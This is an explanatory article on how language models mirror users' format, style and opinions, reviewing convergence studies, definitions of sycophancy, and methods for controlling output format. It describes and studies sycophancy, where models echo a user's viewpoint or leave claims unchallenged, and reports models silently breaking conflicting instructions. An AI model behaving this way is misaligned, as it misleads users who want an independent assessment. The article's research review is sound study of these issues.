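# How language models mirror their users' format, style and opinions, and when this creates an echo chamber

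## What does it mean for a language model to mirror its user?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their answers often resemble the messages they respond to. Mirroring is any change in a model's answer that makes it more like the user's message, history or outlook. For example, a user who writes a numbered list tends to get one in reply, and a user who has revealed a political opinion may get an explanation that leans the same way.

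Much mirroring is harmless or useful, and people also mirror each other. It is more worrying when a chatbot mirrors opinions, because someone who asks it to check a plan wants a second view and may get their own back in better prose. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, warn that chatbots which know a lot about their users may foster echo chambers, settings in which a person's views are reinforced and opposing views are missing or discredited.

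### From context to answer

A language model's context is all the input it uses to write an answer. In a chat product, the context usually starts with standing instructions from the company that runs the service, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation and the newest message. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one of the more likely ones and adds it to the end. This process repeats with each new token included, several hundred times for a page of text.

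The user's message stays in the context while the model generates its answer, so the bullets, spelling and adjectives in the message can affect any token of the answer, as can the question itself. The model's only information about the user is this text and whatever the service adds to it.

Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a slightly higher probability to each token that actually came next in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Given a list of questions, for example, it may add more questions instead of answering them. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, until it reliably answers. In preference training, people or other models judge which of two answers to the same request is better, and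 developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

Those judgements come from different people doing different tasks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares three public collections. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website voted between two answers, usually from two different models. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. A vote alone does not record a reason, so if a bulleted, cheerful answer that agrees with the user beats a sober one that disagrees, the voter may have preferred the bullets, the cheerful tone or the agreement.

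Many chatbots also keep a memory profile, a short summary of the user that the service adds to the context of later conversations. Companies disclose little about how they make these profiles, so Jain and colleagues made their own. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, at about 90 messages each, then had a model build a profile of each student by working through their chat history in chunks of 5,000 tokens. With a profile, the context of a bare question about prices may already show that the user runs the sales team, dislikes long answers and has wanted higher prices since spring.

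### One price rise, two messages

Suppose a firm sells scheduling software to 2,000 small businesses at $50 a month and is thinking of charging $55. Its costs have risen 8% in a year. When it last raised the price, by 5% two years ago, 3% of customers left. In a recent survey, 12% of customers said they would look for another supplier if the price went up again. Its main rival still charges $50.

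A manager attaches the sheet of figures and pastes in some notes ("churn" is the trade's word for customers leaving):

> - costs +8%
> - last rise: only 3% churn
> - price overdue for correction
> - go to $55 in Jan
>
> assessment?

A colleague attaches the same sheet and writes:

> I'm really worried about this plan to raise the price to $55. Roughly one customer in eight has told us they'd start looking elsewhere, our main competitor hasn't changed its price, and I don't think we'd ever win those people back. Could you give me an assessment?

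The figures are the same whoever sends them. At $55, the firm can lose about 9% of its 2,000 customers, keeping 1,819, and still take in as much money as before. A loss of 3% would raise monthly revenue from $100,000 to $106,700, and a loss of 12% would cut it to $96,800. However, the 3% loss followed a smaller price rise, and not everyone who says in a survey that they would look around actually leaves. A careful assessment for either sender would be that the sheet doesn't settle the question, and it might include a suggestion to try the new price on new customers first.

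An assistant could nonetheless copy a good deal from each of them.

| What it could copy | From the manager | From the colleague | Kind of mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Short bullets | One flowing paragraph | Format |
| Tone | Clipped, confident | Anxious, personal | Style |
| Vocabulary | "Churn", "correction" | "Worried", "win those people back" | Mostly style |
| Choice of evidence | Costs, the 3% | The survey, the rival's price | Viewpoint |
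| Conclusion | Raise the price | Leave it alone | Viewpoint |

Format mirroring is copying the layout of the input, including its bullets, headings, length, tags or data structure. Style mirroring is copying the user's tone, register (how formal the language is), word choice or grammar. Viewpoint mirroring is adopting the user's opinion, framing or weighting of the evidence.

An answer can mirror a user's format, style or opinion without mirroring the other two. Four neutral bullets that give the manager the 9% threshold, the 3%, the 12% and a verdict of "unclear" mirror only the format. A single brisk paragraph that repeats the word "churn" and reaches the same verdict mirrors only the style. A formal two-page memo with headings and complete sentences mirrors only the opinion if it opens with rising costs, mentions the survey in a subordinate clause on the second page and recommends $55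 in January. The memo is the only one of the three answers that lacks an independent assessment. Because it looks nothing like the manager's note, a reader checking for surface resemblance would not notice the problem.

The choice of evidence counts as part of an answer's viewpoint, even when the answer draws no conclusion. Jain and colleagues make the same point about politics, where a model can describe a news story from a liberal or conservative perspective without endorsing the user's position. An answer that gives the colleague three sentences on the survey and none on costs favors one side, even if it then adds "this is your decision".

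The vocabulary row is hard to classify because a shared word can carry an opinion. "Churn" is only jargon, but "correction" implies that something was wrong, so an answer that discusses "the timing of the correction" implies that $50 was too low. Any test that counts shared words will score the two words the same.

A single answer also seldom proves that a model has mirrored its user. Many chatbots use bullets for everyone, and a model might recommend the rise to anybody who supplied that sheet. Mirroring means that the answer changes with the user, so detecting it requires comparing the answers that two different users get when they send the same figures.

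### Instructions, explanations and flattery

A model mirrors its user when it matches their format, style or opinions without being asked to. If the manager had asked for "five bullets, max", a bulleted reply would simply follow the instruction. The same distinction applies to content. Someone who writes "Write the strongest case for the rise so the board can attack it" is asking for a one-sided text and knows the reply will be one. The manager in the example asked for an assessment, and "go to $55 in Jan" states an opinion without asking the model to agree. The distinction is harder to draw for layout, because someone who writes in bullets may want bullets back and not think to say so.

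Fitting an explanation to what the user knows is also different from mirroring. If the colleague works in design and has never heard of a break-even point, a good answer defines it and works through the sum, which makes the answer longer and less like the colleague's message. Research on human conversation also separates the two. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) lists convergence toward another person separately from "attuning", which means adjusting to the other person's level of knowledge and conversational goals.

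Sycophancy is agreement with or praise of a user beyond what the evidence warrants. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions that must all hold. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a self-image; the answer must shift toward that cue; and the shift must damage what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined, overstating certainty or dropping relevant alternatives. They say that politeness, a friendly tone or stylistic adaptation alone does not meet the second condition. By this definition, the four neutral bullets are not sycophantic. The two-page memo meets all three conditions even if every sentence in it is true, because the definition does not require a factual error.

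Agreement alone doesn't show that a model is mirroring its user either. If the survey had found only 2% of customers ready to look elsewhere, backing the manager would have been sound advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues account for this in their measurements. Their automated grader first labels the user's claim (valid, refuted, unsupported, contested and so on), then classifies how far the answer goes along with it, and flags the answer only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging. On 299 answers, the grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers 275 times. The labellers were three of the paper's authors, who had discussed their disagreements before settling their labels, so the figure probably overstates the grader's accuracy somewhat. Still, it suggests that people can distinguish justified agreement from a failure to challenge the user.

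Researchers use the terms differently. Jain et al. treat sycophancy as excessive mirroring and divide it into agreement sycophancy, which reflects a user's flattering self-image, and perspective sycophancy, which reflects the user's viewpoint. They acknowledge that calling the second kind "excessive" is a value judgement. As the terms are defined here, sycophancy and mirroring overlap, but neither includes all of the other. For example, an answer that calls the colleague's paragraph brilliant analysis is sycophantic, but the praise doesn't mirror the message, because the colleague never claimed to be brilliant.

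Askell and Carlsmith draw a similar distinction in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They write that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user".

### Why people mirror each other

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on people. In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles began developing what is now communication accommodation theory, at first to explain why speakers change their accent or language depending on who is listening. Accommodation covers all such adjustments. Convergence is movement toward the other person's way of speaking, and divergence is movement away from it, usually to mark membership of a different group. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured convergence in ChatGPT logs and found that ChatGPT converged more strongly than its users did.

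*Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) gives two main motives for converging. People like those who resemble them, so a speaker may converge to win approval. A shared way of speaking also makes communication more effective, because each party can predict the other more easily. John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, matched the formality of four senators who questioned him at the 1973 Watergate hearings, presumably to sound convincing. Status affects who converges. The talk-show host Larry King shifted the pitch of his voice toward President Clinton's, whereas Vice-President Dan Quayle accommodated more to King than King did to him.

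Convergence has drawbacks. A student who starts to talk like the professor may impress the professor but seem like a traitor to other students. Copying that goes beyond what the listener expects can seem artificial or condescending, and Giles and Gardikiotis tie the benefits of accommodation, such as better rapport and mutual understanding, to calibrating it well. Matching someone's language also doesn't always express goodwill. Giles and Ogay describe a norm in Spain that Catalan was to be used only among Catalans. Castilian speakers who tried Catalan often got a reply in Castilian, which matched their own language but kept them at a distance.

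The psychologists Simon Garrod and Martin Pickering focus more on the mental processes behind mirroring than on the motives. *Why is conversation so easy?* (2004) argues that people use the same mental representations to understand language and to produce it. A word or construction that someone has just heard is therefore already active when their own turn comes, and reusing it takes less effort. Reuse also helps the listener predict what comes next. In an example from *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models*, a listener cannot tell whether a speaker will say "chef" or "cook" until one of them has used "cook", after which "cook" is the likelier word. Participants in *Stronger Syntactic Alignment in the Presence of an Interlocutor* copied sentence structures more when they had a conversation partner than when they did the same task without one, so habit is not the only cause.

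Garrod and Pickering illustrate alignment with a game in which two players, each looking at a maze on a screen, tell each other where they are. Some pairs came to describe the maze as a set of shapes, and called a box that stuck out on the right a "right indicator". Others counted squares, as in "two along, two up". The schemes were often idiosyncratic, but both members of a pair used the same one. In Garrod and Pickering's account, shared words and grammar help to produce a shared picture of who and what is involved in a situation, where things are, and what causes what.

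People can share a picture of a situation without agreeing about it. Those who argue or lie still have to understand each other, and Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, note that a player who lied about a position would still describe it in the partner's scheme. But a shared picture is more than shared wording. The manager and the colleague could argue all afternoon over whether churn will stay under 9%, and by the end both would have accepted, without discussing it, that churn is what decides the price.

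## How closely do models copy a user's words and grammar?

The colleague who worried about the $55 price wrote that the main competitor "hasn't changed its price". If the assistant's answer also contains a "not" or an "n't", the assistant may have copied the negation, or the answer may just be long enough to need one. The same goes for an "and", a "they" or a subordinate clause. To measure this copying, researchers count such features over thousands of exchanges and compare the counts with an estimate of what the model would have written anyway. They make that estimate in different ways, which explains much of the conflict between their results.

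Many studies of mirroring count function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions and negations. People rarely choose these words consciously and use them whatever the subject, so they are a fairly good measure of style. The usual tool is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that sorts words into categories.

### Two formulas

Style matching compares how much of a feature each side uses. If *a* is the amount in the user's turn and *b* the amount in the reply, then

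> style matching = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

The score is 1 when the amounts are equal and 0 when only one side uses the feature. If pronouns make up 6% of the user's words and 2% of the assistant's, the score is 1 − 4/8 = .50. The formula works for length too, so a 60-word answer to a 20-word message also scores .50.

Swapping the two speakers leaves the score unchanged, so it can't show who moved toward whom. It also can't show whether anyone moved, since two strangers who both write formally will match from the start. A category that neither speaker used can also count as a match. *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* (Chang and Wang, 2025) adds 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives any such category a perfect score of 1.

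Conditional convergence looks only at whether a feature is present in a turn:

> conditional convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the user's turn has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose a user negates something in 40 of 100 exchanges. The assistant negates in 28 of its 40 replies to those turns (.70) and in 17 of its other 60 replies (.28), which makes 45 of 100 replies overall (.45). The score is .70 − .45 = .25. An assistant that negated equally often whether or not the user did would score about zero, and one that negated less often after the user did would score below zero.

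This formula measures copying in one direction, so researchers can also reverse it to measure how far users follow the assistant. It also subtracts the assistant's habits, so an assistant that uses negation in 90% of its replies, whatever the user writes, scores zero. However, an assistant with that 90% baseline could never score above .10, because a probability can't exceed 1. A low score on a very common word may only reflect this limit. Neither formula removes the effect of the question itself. If a user asks why a program doesn't start, even an assistant that copies nothing will probably reply that it "doesn't start because" of something.

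### Models in a human speaker's place

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations from the sixth turn onward. They used 2,707 English dialogues from a corpus of everyday exchanges for language learners, film scripts, and interviews on the American radio network NPR. The model wrote replies of up to 40 tokens each, while the other speaker's lines stayed unchanged. The researchers compared each reply with the original human line at that point and with a random line from the same collection.

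The study tested sixteen models on three collections of dialogue, which makes 48 cases. The models were four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Their replies resembled the preceding line significantly more than random lines did in 39 cases for length, 41 for reused words and all 48 for proper nouns. They resembled it more than the human's own reply did in 30 cases for length and 38 for reused words, but in only 17 for proper nouns and between 5 and 27 for function words, depending on the class.

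Some of this excess has little to do with responding to a partner. The largest pretrained Llama model uses few quantifiers ("some", "many", "all"), whether or not the line before contains one. Since only about a quarter of the human lines contain a quantifier, a model that rarely uses them will match most of the time. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while the model's reply is "Do you want them delivered?" The model's line counts as the closer match in quantifiers because, like the customer's, it contains none.

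How closely people match each other also varies. Film characters barely matched each other's function words. Of the nine classes, only auxiliary verbs matched more closely than in the random lines. In the radio interviews, hosts and guests have different roles, so their turns differ in length. Models matched turn length more closely than the people did, which made them less like a real guest.

Instruction tuning reduced convergence with the partner's language on most measures, especially in the Gemma models. One reason is that the tuned models used more conjunctions than the people they replaced, which moved their conjunction rate away from the partner's. Proper nouns were the exception, because tuned models repeated names from the previous line more often than people did, while pretrained models stayed near the human level. Larger models were slightly closer to human behavior, but the difference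 was not significant.

Blevins and colleagues also compared the model's first line with all five lines before it. People tend to resemble their own earlier lines more than their partner's. On most measures the models did the same, matching the earlier lines of the speaker they had replaced, so what a model copies depends on its role. In a chat product, the assistant's own earlier answers are also in the context and may influence the next one as much as the user's messages do.

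### Real conversations with ChatGPT

An assistant normally answers requests rather than finishing other people's dialogues. Blevins's later solo study, which found that ChatGPT converged more than its users, avoids this problem by using WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share. It measures conditional convergence in both directions, using up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese). For comparison, it applies the same measure to everyday English dialogues and a technical support chat between people.

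| English feature | ChatGPT toward user | User toward ChatGPT | People, everyday dialogue | People asking for technical help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | .442 | .141 | .132 | .104 |
| Function words, average | .068 | .035 | .036 | .022 |
| Negations | .213 | .081 | −.005 | .012 |
| Prepositions | .022 | .018 | .030 | .019 |

On average, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use a given noun if the user had just used it. For users repeating ChatGPT's nouns, the increase was 14 points, about the same as when people talk to each other. In all eight languages studied, ChatGPT adapted its use of both nouns and function words to the other side more than its users did.

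The noun result is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Blevins counted the 100 most frequent nouns in each language and, where a suitable dictionary existed, kept only those with at least one synonym, so that repeating a noun would reflect a choice. But the English list includes "code", "file" and "script", and an assistant asked to repair code has no natural alternative to the word "code". Some asymmetry in nouns would also appear without any stylistic copying, because the assistant has to address whatever the user raises and the user can change the subject. Length probably adds to this asymmetry, since a long answer has more chances to repeat a noun and the English messages average over 200 tokens, against about 14 in the everyday dialogues and 20 in the support chat.

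Function words depend less on the topic, and the gap for them is much smaller, at about three percentage points. The exception is negation, where ChatGPT followed its users far more than people followed each other, although here too a question about what doesn't work invites an answer in the negative. The gap for prepositions is tiny, which is consistent with a ceiling effect, since nearly every answer of a few hundred words contains one.

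All of these conversations are with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the conversations can't show how much a current assistant adopts its user's words and grammar.

### Shared grammar and borrowed grammar

People can copy a sentence's grammar without copying its words. Someone who has just read "I gave you the book" is more likely to write "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". To find such repetitions in large amounts of text, researchers use a parser, a program that breaks a sentence into nested constructions. For instance, "The reader reviewed the paper" consists of a noun phrase ("The reader") and a verb phrase ("reviewed the paper"), and the verb phrase consists of a verb and another noun phrase. Each of these combinations is a grammar rule, and researchers can check which rules from one turn reappear in the next.

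Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, did this for the everyday dialogues that Blevins and colleagues had generated, at 1,901 points per model. The first result seems to contradict theirs. Instruction-tuned models reused between 19% and 26% of the rules in the preceding human line, while pretrained models reused between 14% and 17%. The tuned model reused more than its pretrained version in all eight pairs, and every tuned model also reused more than the human reply had.

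But the tuned models' replies also used a wider range of grammatical rules. A reply with many different constructions will share some with almost any message, and the tuned models overlapped more than the pretrained ones even with unrelated lines from other dialogues. Replacing the unrelated line with the real one raised overlap less for the tuned models than for the pretrained ones. When Eberstadt held the number of different rules in the reply constant, the result reversed, and instruction tuning lowered the odds of reusing a given rule by about 40%.

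In a hypothetical example, a user's message contains ten constructions. One reply contains 40, five of which also occur in the message, and another contains eight, three of which do. The first reply repeats more of the user's constructions (half, compared with three tenths), but they make up a smaller share of that reply (an eighth, compared with three eighths).

Which reply is the better copy depends on how copying is measured. The first repeats more of the user's grammar, but it may just be the rich, varied paragraph that the assistant writes for everyone, so the second is the better candidate for the reply that the message shaped more strongly. Only overlap caused by the user's message counts as mirroring, and by that standard the pretrained models mirror grammar more than the tuned ones. With the size of the reply held constant, the pretrained models' odds of reusing a grammatical rule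 were two to two and a half times those of the human replies. Five of the tuned models were modestly above the human level, and three Gemma models showed no detectable difference from it.

But holding length constant can also remove real mirroring from the result, because a user's long, elaborate message may lead the model to write a long, elaborate answer. Eberstadt therefore presents the corrected figures as descriptive comparisons rather than estimates of cause and effect.

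This also shows how the two studies' findings on instruction tuning can both be correct. Style matching falls whenever a reply contains more of a feature than the user's turn did, but additions never lower total overlap. Suppose a tuned model repeats the user's constructions and then adds two clauses of its own, joined by "and" and "but". The extra conjunctions lower its style matching, while the extra clauses either raise its overlap in grammar or leave it unchanged.

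### Does the resemblance grow?

The evidence is mixed on whether a model sounds more like its user as a conversation goes on and the context contains more of the user's writing. Blevins tested 32 trends in the ChatGPT logs, one for each combination of language, speaker and type of word. Ten were statistically significant, some rising and some falling. For example, ChatGPT's convergence on nouns rose slightly in English but fell steeply in Chinese. Similarity can grow even when the trend is flat, because a speaker who moves toward a partner by the same small amount at every turn may end up sounding much like them.

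*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) found a different pattern in 1,319 English conversations from the same collection with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. It compared the similarity of speakers in the same conversation with that of speakers from different conversations. The model adapted strongly in its first reply and then leveled off. Its users changed more slowly, converging in their use of personal pronouns over later turns.

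The clearest evidence that copying grows during a conversation comes from conversations between models. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, wrote 17 language personas for GPT-4o and had each persona talk to every other about what makes a day good. They then checked whether the grammar rules one speaker used in the last 49% of a conversation had appeared in the other speaker's part of the first 49%. They compared this with the same check against the first part of an unrelated conversation. For a rule of average frequency, the odds of finding it were about 22% higher in the same conversation than in the unrelated one. The same method gave about 26% for recorded telephone calls between people. Because every GPT-4o conversation had the same topic, a change of subject can't explain the difference.

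In the second experiment, one pair of personas had 506 conversations, and their grammar grew steadily more alike, fastest near the beginning. On its own this would be weaker evidence, since two personas that both gradually reverted to GPT-4o's default style would also grow more alike. But that can't easily explain the first experiment, where a speaker repeated grammar rules from its own partner more than from strangers.

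Models can also reuse each other's words without repeating each other's content. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that as conversations between models went on, vocabulary narrowed and consecutive turns shared longer sequences of words, while similarity of meaning stayed flat or fell.

Chang and Wang tested whether style matching between users and models grows during conversations. They used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants born in 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They calculated style matching for 112 word categories, and of the 98 with a significant result, 58 rose faster than the average trend and 40 rose more slowly. They concluded that users and models converge over time. That conclusion is too strong, because some categories have to lie above any average. The split mainly shows which kinds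 of words moved most. Matching rose faster for grammatical words than for words about psychological states or time.

Chang and Wang also sorted users' countries of birth by Hofstede's cultural dimensions, a widely used set of national scores for traits such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Style matching differed significantly on only one dimension. Users from more hierarchical countries and their chatbots matched each other more closely in words of obligation such as "must" and "have to". Chang and Wang separately tested whether one side's earlier word use helped predict the other side's next turn. For users from the most individualist countries, the model followed the user in 72% of word categories and the user followed the model in 33%. For the most collectivist countries, the figures were 64% and 37%. In both groups the model followed the user more than the reverse, which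 agrees with the ChatGPT logs, but conversations in PRISM average only 3.4 exchanges, which is short for this kind of test.

### When researchers find no convergence

Several studies report little convergence, or a decline in similarity. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) used WildChat, as Blevins did, but selected 15,881 longer English conversations. It scored each reply by its average similarity to the previous turn in vocabulary, function words, polite markers such as hedges and thanks, and emotional tone. The assistant's score fell over the course of 56% of conversations and rose in 44%. In a comparison set of human conversations, the overall score also dropped at first but then stabilized.

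The choice of measure could explain much of the difference from Blevins. Mitiaeva and Xiao calculate shared vocabulary by dividing the number of words that occur in both turns by the number that occur in either. If a user writes 20 different words and the assistant repeats all of them in an answer with 100 different words, the score is 20/100, or .20. If the next answer repeats all 20 but uses 200 different words, the score drops to .10, although the assistant has copied just as much. For one of the two speakers, vocabulary matching also fell in 60% of the human conversations, more often than for ChatGPT.

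Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether two speakers' sentences become closer in complexity in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*. They measured complexity in four ways, including the depth of the grammatical tree and the distance between words that depend on each other. They divided each conversation into eight phases and checked whether the gap between the speakers narrowed from the first phase to the last. Then they shuffled the turns and checked again, since a real trend should disappear in random order.

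In 7,850 English conversations between people and various chatbots, the gap between the two sides' main complexity scores narrowed 41% of the time, compared with 47% after shuffling. None of the four measures showed significant convergence, in English or in a smaller German set. When people explained a board game to each other in German, the gap narrowed 76% of the time, compared with 48% after shuffling. Convergence between people was also inconsistent, since one of the five collections of human conversations showed none and two others converged on only one of the four measures, one of them only at a lenient threshold.

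A model that copies its user a great deal could still produce this result. If the model adapts in its first reply and then holds steady, as Chen and colleagues found for GPT-4o, the gap won't narrow afterward. A test of change over time will then show no effect, even though a comparison with a different user would show a clear one. Complexity is also a coarse measure, since two sentences can be equally complex without sharing any constructions.

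Wang and colleagues did find convergence between people and chatbots when they compared the four complexity measures jointly. The distance between the speakers fell steadily in both the English and the German chats, but in only one of the five collections of conversations between people. A match on this joint comparison can mean that one speaker's simpler constructions go with longer dependencies in the other's sentences, which few readers would call copying.

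*LLMs stick to the point, humans to style* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea that models copy users' style too closely. It compared human answers to 3,200 questions about medicine, finance and general topics with answers from eight models, including ChatGPT. One program scored how similar each answer was to its question in meaning, and another scored similarity in style across 40 features, including formality, emoji and passive voice. The models' answers were closer to the questions in meaning, but the human answers were closer in style wherever the questions were long enough to have much of a style.

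They then tested whether each answer fitted its own question better than it fitted other questions from the same source. The humans and all the models passed this test for meaning. For style, the humans passed it in three of the four sources, though by small margins, and no model passed it in any. The models seem to have answered everyone in much the same style.

Blevins and colleagues also used a random baseline, so the baseline alone can't explain why they found so much convergence. Their models had to continue somebody else's dialogue in very short lines, which partly depends on copying the surrounding style, whereas Durandard and colleagues put a single question to an assistant, which answered in its usual voice. Durandard and colleagues' style score also combines 40 features, so a model that matches a user's negations but not their emoji and informality may appear unresponsive. The two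 studies' results for words do agree. Durandard and colleagues found that models reused a larger share of the question's words than people did, and they suggest that this may be why the answers scored so high on meaning.

A much larger study, *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, presented in August 2026, found a similar pattern. Of 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong, about 77% converged in meaning and about 57% diverged in language. The AI adapted more than the user did. Convergence varied in some conversations, including those that kept to a narrow topic, which is a reason to interpret convergence in meaning carefully. If a user asks five questions about mortgages and the model answers them, the texts will be close in meaning even if the model hasn't adopted the user's opinions.

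Divergence in language and turn-by-turn copying can also occur in the same conversation. For example, a user might send casual ten-word messages while the assistant's formal answers grow from 200 words to 300. Style matching for length would fall from .10 to .06, and the formality gap would stay wide. But the assistant may use negation far more often after the user does, and score .25 on conditional convergence throughout. Depending on the measure, a researcher could calculate correctly and report either that the two diverge or that the model overconverges.

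Together, the studies suggest that models copy only some aspects of a user's style. Models reuse a user's content words heavily, partly because they have to discuss the same things. They copy function words and grammar less, though more than people do in some settings and less than people do in others. They often keep their own overall manner, including length and formality.

### Newer models

The models measured so far are much older than the latest ones. The newest in the WildChat studies is GPT-4.1 Mini, from 2025, which accounts for 8.5% of the conversations that Mitiaeva and Xiao analyzed. They found that GPT-3.5 sustained the closest matching over a conversation, while matching declined most steeply for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Later models may have a firmer style of their own, or they may only give longer answers, which can lower the vocabulary score.

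There is only indirect evidence of how closely the models of 2026 copy a user's words and grammar. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had recent models guess which company's model had written a text and explain the guess. According to the explanations, GPT models hedge, use curly quotation marks and leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude models put spaces around their dashes, and Gemini models use many adjectives and intensifiers. These consistent habits fit the finding that chatbots answer everyone in a similar style, but a model with such habits could still copy its users. For example, it could put spaces around its dashes for everyone but say "churn" only to users who said it first. To test for copying, a researcher would have to send a current model the same request in several styles and compare the answers.

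## When is copying the user's format what the work needs?

For some work, an answer in the wrong format is useless, however good its content. Suppose the scheduling firm's support desk uses a program that passes each customer message to a model, reads the category in the reply and puts the message in the right team's queue. If the program is written to match the single word "billing" and the model writes "This looks like a billing question", the message may never reach anyone. Similarly, a program that moves names and amounts from invoices into a database needs the model to put each value under the correct field name.

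People can depend on exact forms too. A nurse may look for allergies in the same place on every discharge summary, and a lawyer may reuse the wording of a clause because a small change could alter its meaning. Code added to an existing project should follow its conventions for naming and error handling so that colleagues can read it easily. Someone who wants an email drafted in their own voice is asking the model to copy their style.

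*From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) studied 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications. A prompt template is a reusable request with gaps that a program fills in. Apart from ordinary text, the most common output format was JSON, which stores data in named fields, as in `{"category": "billing"}`. Developers can get such a format in several ways, from writing the prompt in the desired style to preventing the model from producing any other format.

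### From a matching prompt to explicit rules

The weakest method relies on format mirroring. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide for developers, says that a prompt's formatting "might influence" the style of the response. It suggests, for example, that removing Markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and bullets) from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the answer. The guide recommends this for developers who still have trouble controlling the format. "Might" is appropriate because chatbots often keep their own style whatever the user's. A manager who writes in paragraphs is more likely to get paragraphs back, but may not.

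Worked examples give more control. The developer puts a few sample inputs and ideal outputs in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. They are especially useful for things that are hard to describe, such as a personal voice. Three of the manager's old emails show how the manager greets people, how long the sentences are and how blunt the tone is, details missing from an instruction like "make it sound like me".

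But a model can also copy features that the examples share by accident. The same guide therefore advises developers to vary their examples enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. If all three emails announce bad news, the model may write a party invitation in an apologetic tone. If every billing complaint among the sample tickets is labeled "urgent", the model may mark a routine question about an invoice as urgent. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) adds that its newer models are very sensitive to details in examples, which makes an unrepresentative set riskier.

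A model has less to guess when the prompt spells out the format. Mao and colleagues compared three ways of asking GPT-4o for JSON and had people rate the results from 1 to 5. Format scored 3.21 when the prompt only included the word "JSON", 4.86 when it also named the fields, and 4.96 when it included a description of each field. Content improved too, from 3.50 to 4.30 and then 4.53, presumably because a description such as "the sender's username, starting with @" makes the field's meaning clear. Only 44% of the JSON templates in their collection included field descriptions.

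Models may also surround correct JSON with commentary, which can stop a program from reading it. In a small test with 15 prompts, Mao and colleagues found that an older Llama model returned the JSON alone only 40% of the time, even when the prompt described every field. Adding a line to the prompt that forbade any other text raised this to 100%.

Recent models still fail fairly often to follow several format rules at once. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 5,000 requests with three rules each, such as avoiding bullet points and including a heading. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed all three rules in 83% and 82% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 60% and the small Qwen3.5-9B in 52%. The researchers had discarded the easiest requests, so failures are probably rarer in everyday use.

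Gao and colleagues also recorded how each model formatted its answer to the same question without any rules. Qwen3.6-27B, which they examined more closely, followed 87% of the rules that agreed with its usual format and 84% of the rules that conflicted with it. A user whose house style differs from the model's usual format is therefore slightly less likely to get that style.

Exact lengths are harder for models to match. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models, most of them now old, on requests for answers of between 16 and 8,192 words. GPT-4o missed exact word counts by 31% on average, and o3-mini, the most accurate model, missed them by 13%. Most models did much better with an upper limit, so "at most 200 words" is a safer instruction than "200 words".

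Instructions can also contradict each other, for instance when a template calls for exactly five sentences and a later line asks for at least ten. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ConInstruct* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at detecting such conflicts when asked to look for them, but mentioned them in only 45% of cases when it was just given the conflicting request. GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts, so the user may not notice which instruction it broke.

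### Constrained decoding

The strictest method is structured output, which forces the answer to fit a schema, a machine-readable list of fields and permitted values. Developers used to have a less strict method, which was to write the first characters of the answer themselves. If they wrote an opening brace, the model would usually continue with JSON. Claude models from 4.6 onward don't support this, and Anthropic's guide directs developers to structured output instead. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.5 to take schemas out of the prompt where possible and rely on its Structured Outputs feature.

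Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation guarantees that answers will fit the schema and names constrained decoding as the technique behind this. The support desk's schema might have two required fields:

> category: "billing", "bug" or "account"
>
> urgent: true or false

The answer then takes shape as follows:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as it always does.
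2. The software works out which tokens could still lead to an answer that fits the schema, and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token, adds it to the answer and returns to the first step, until the answer is complete.

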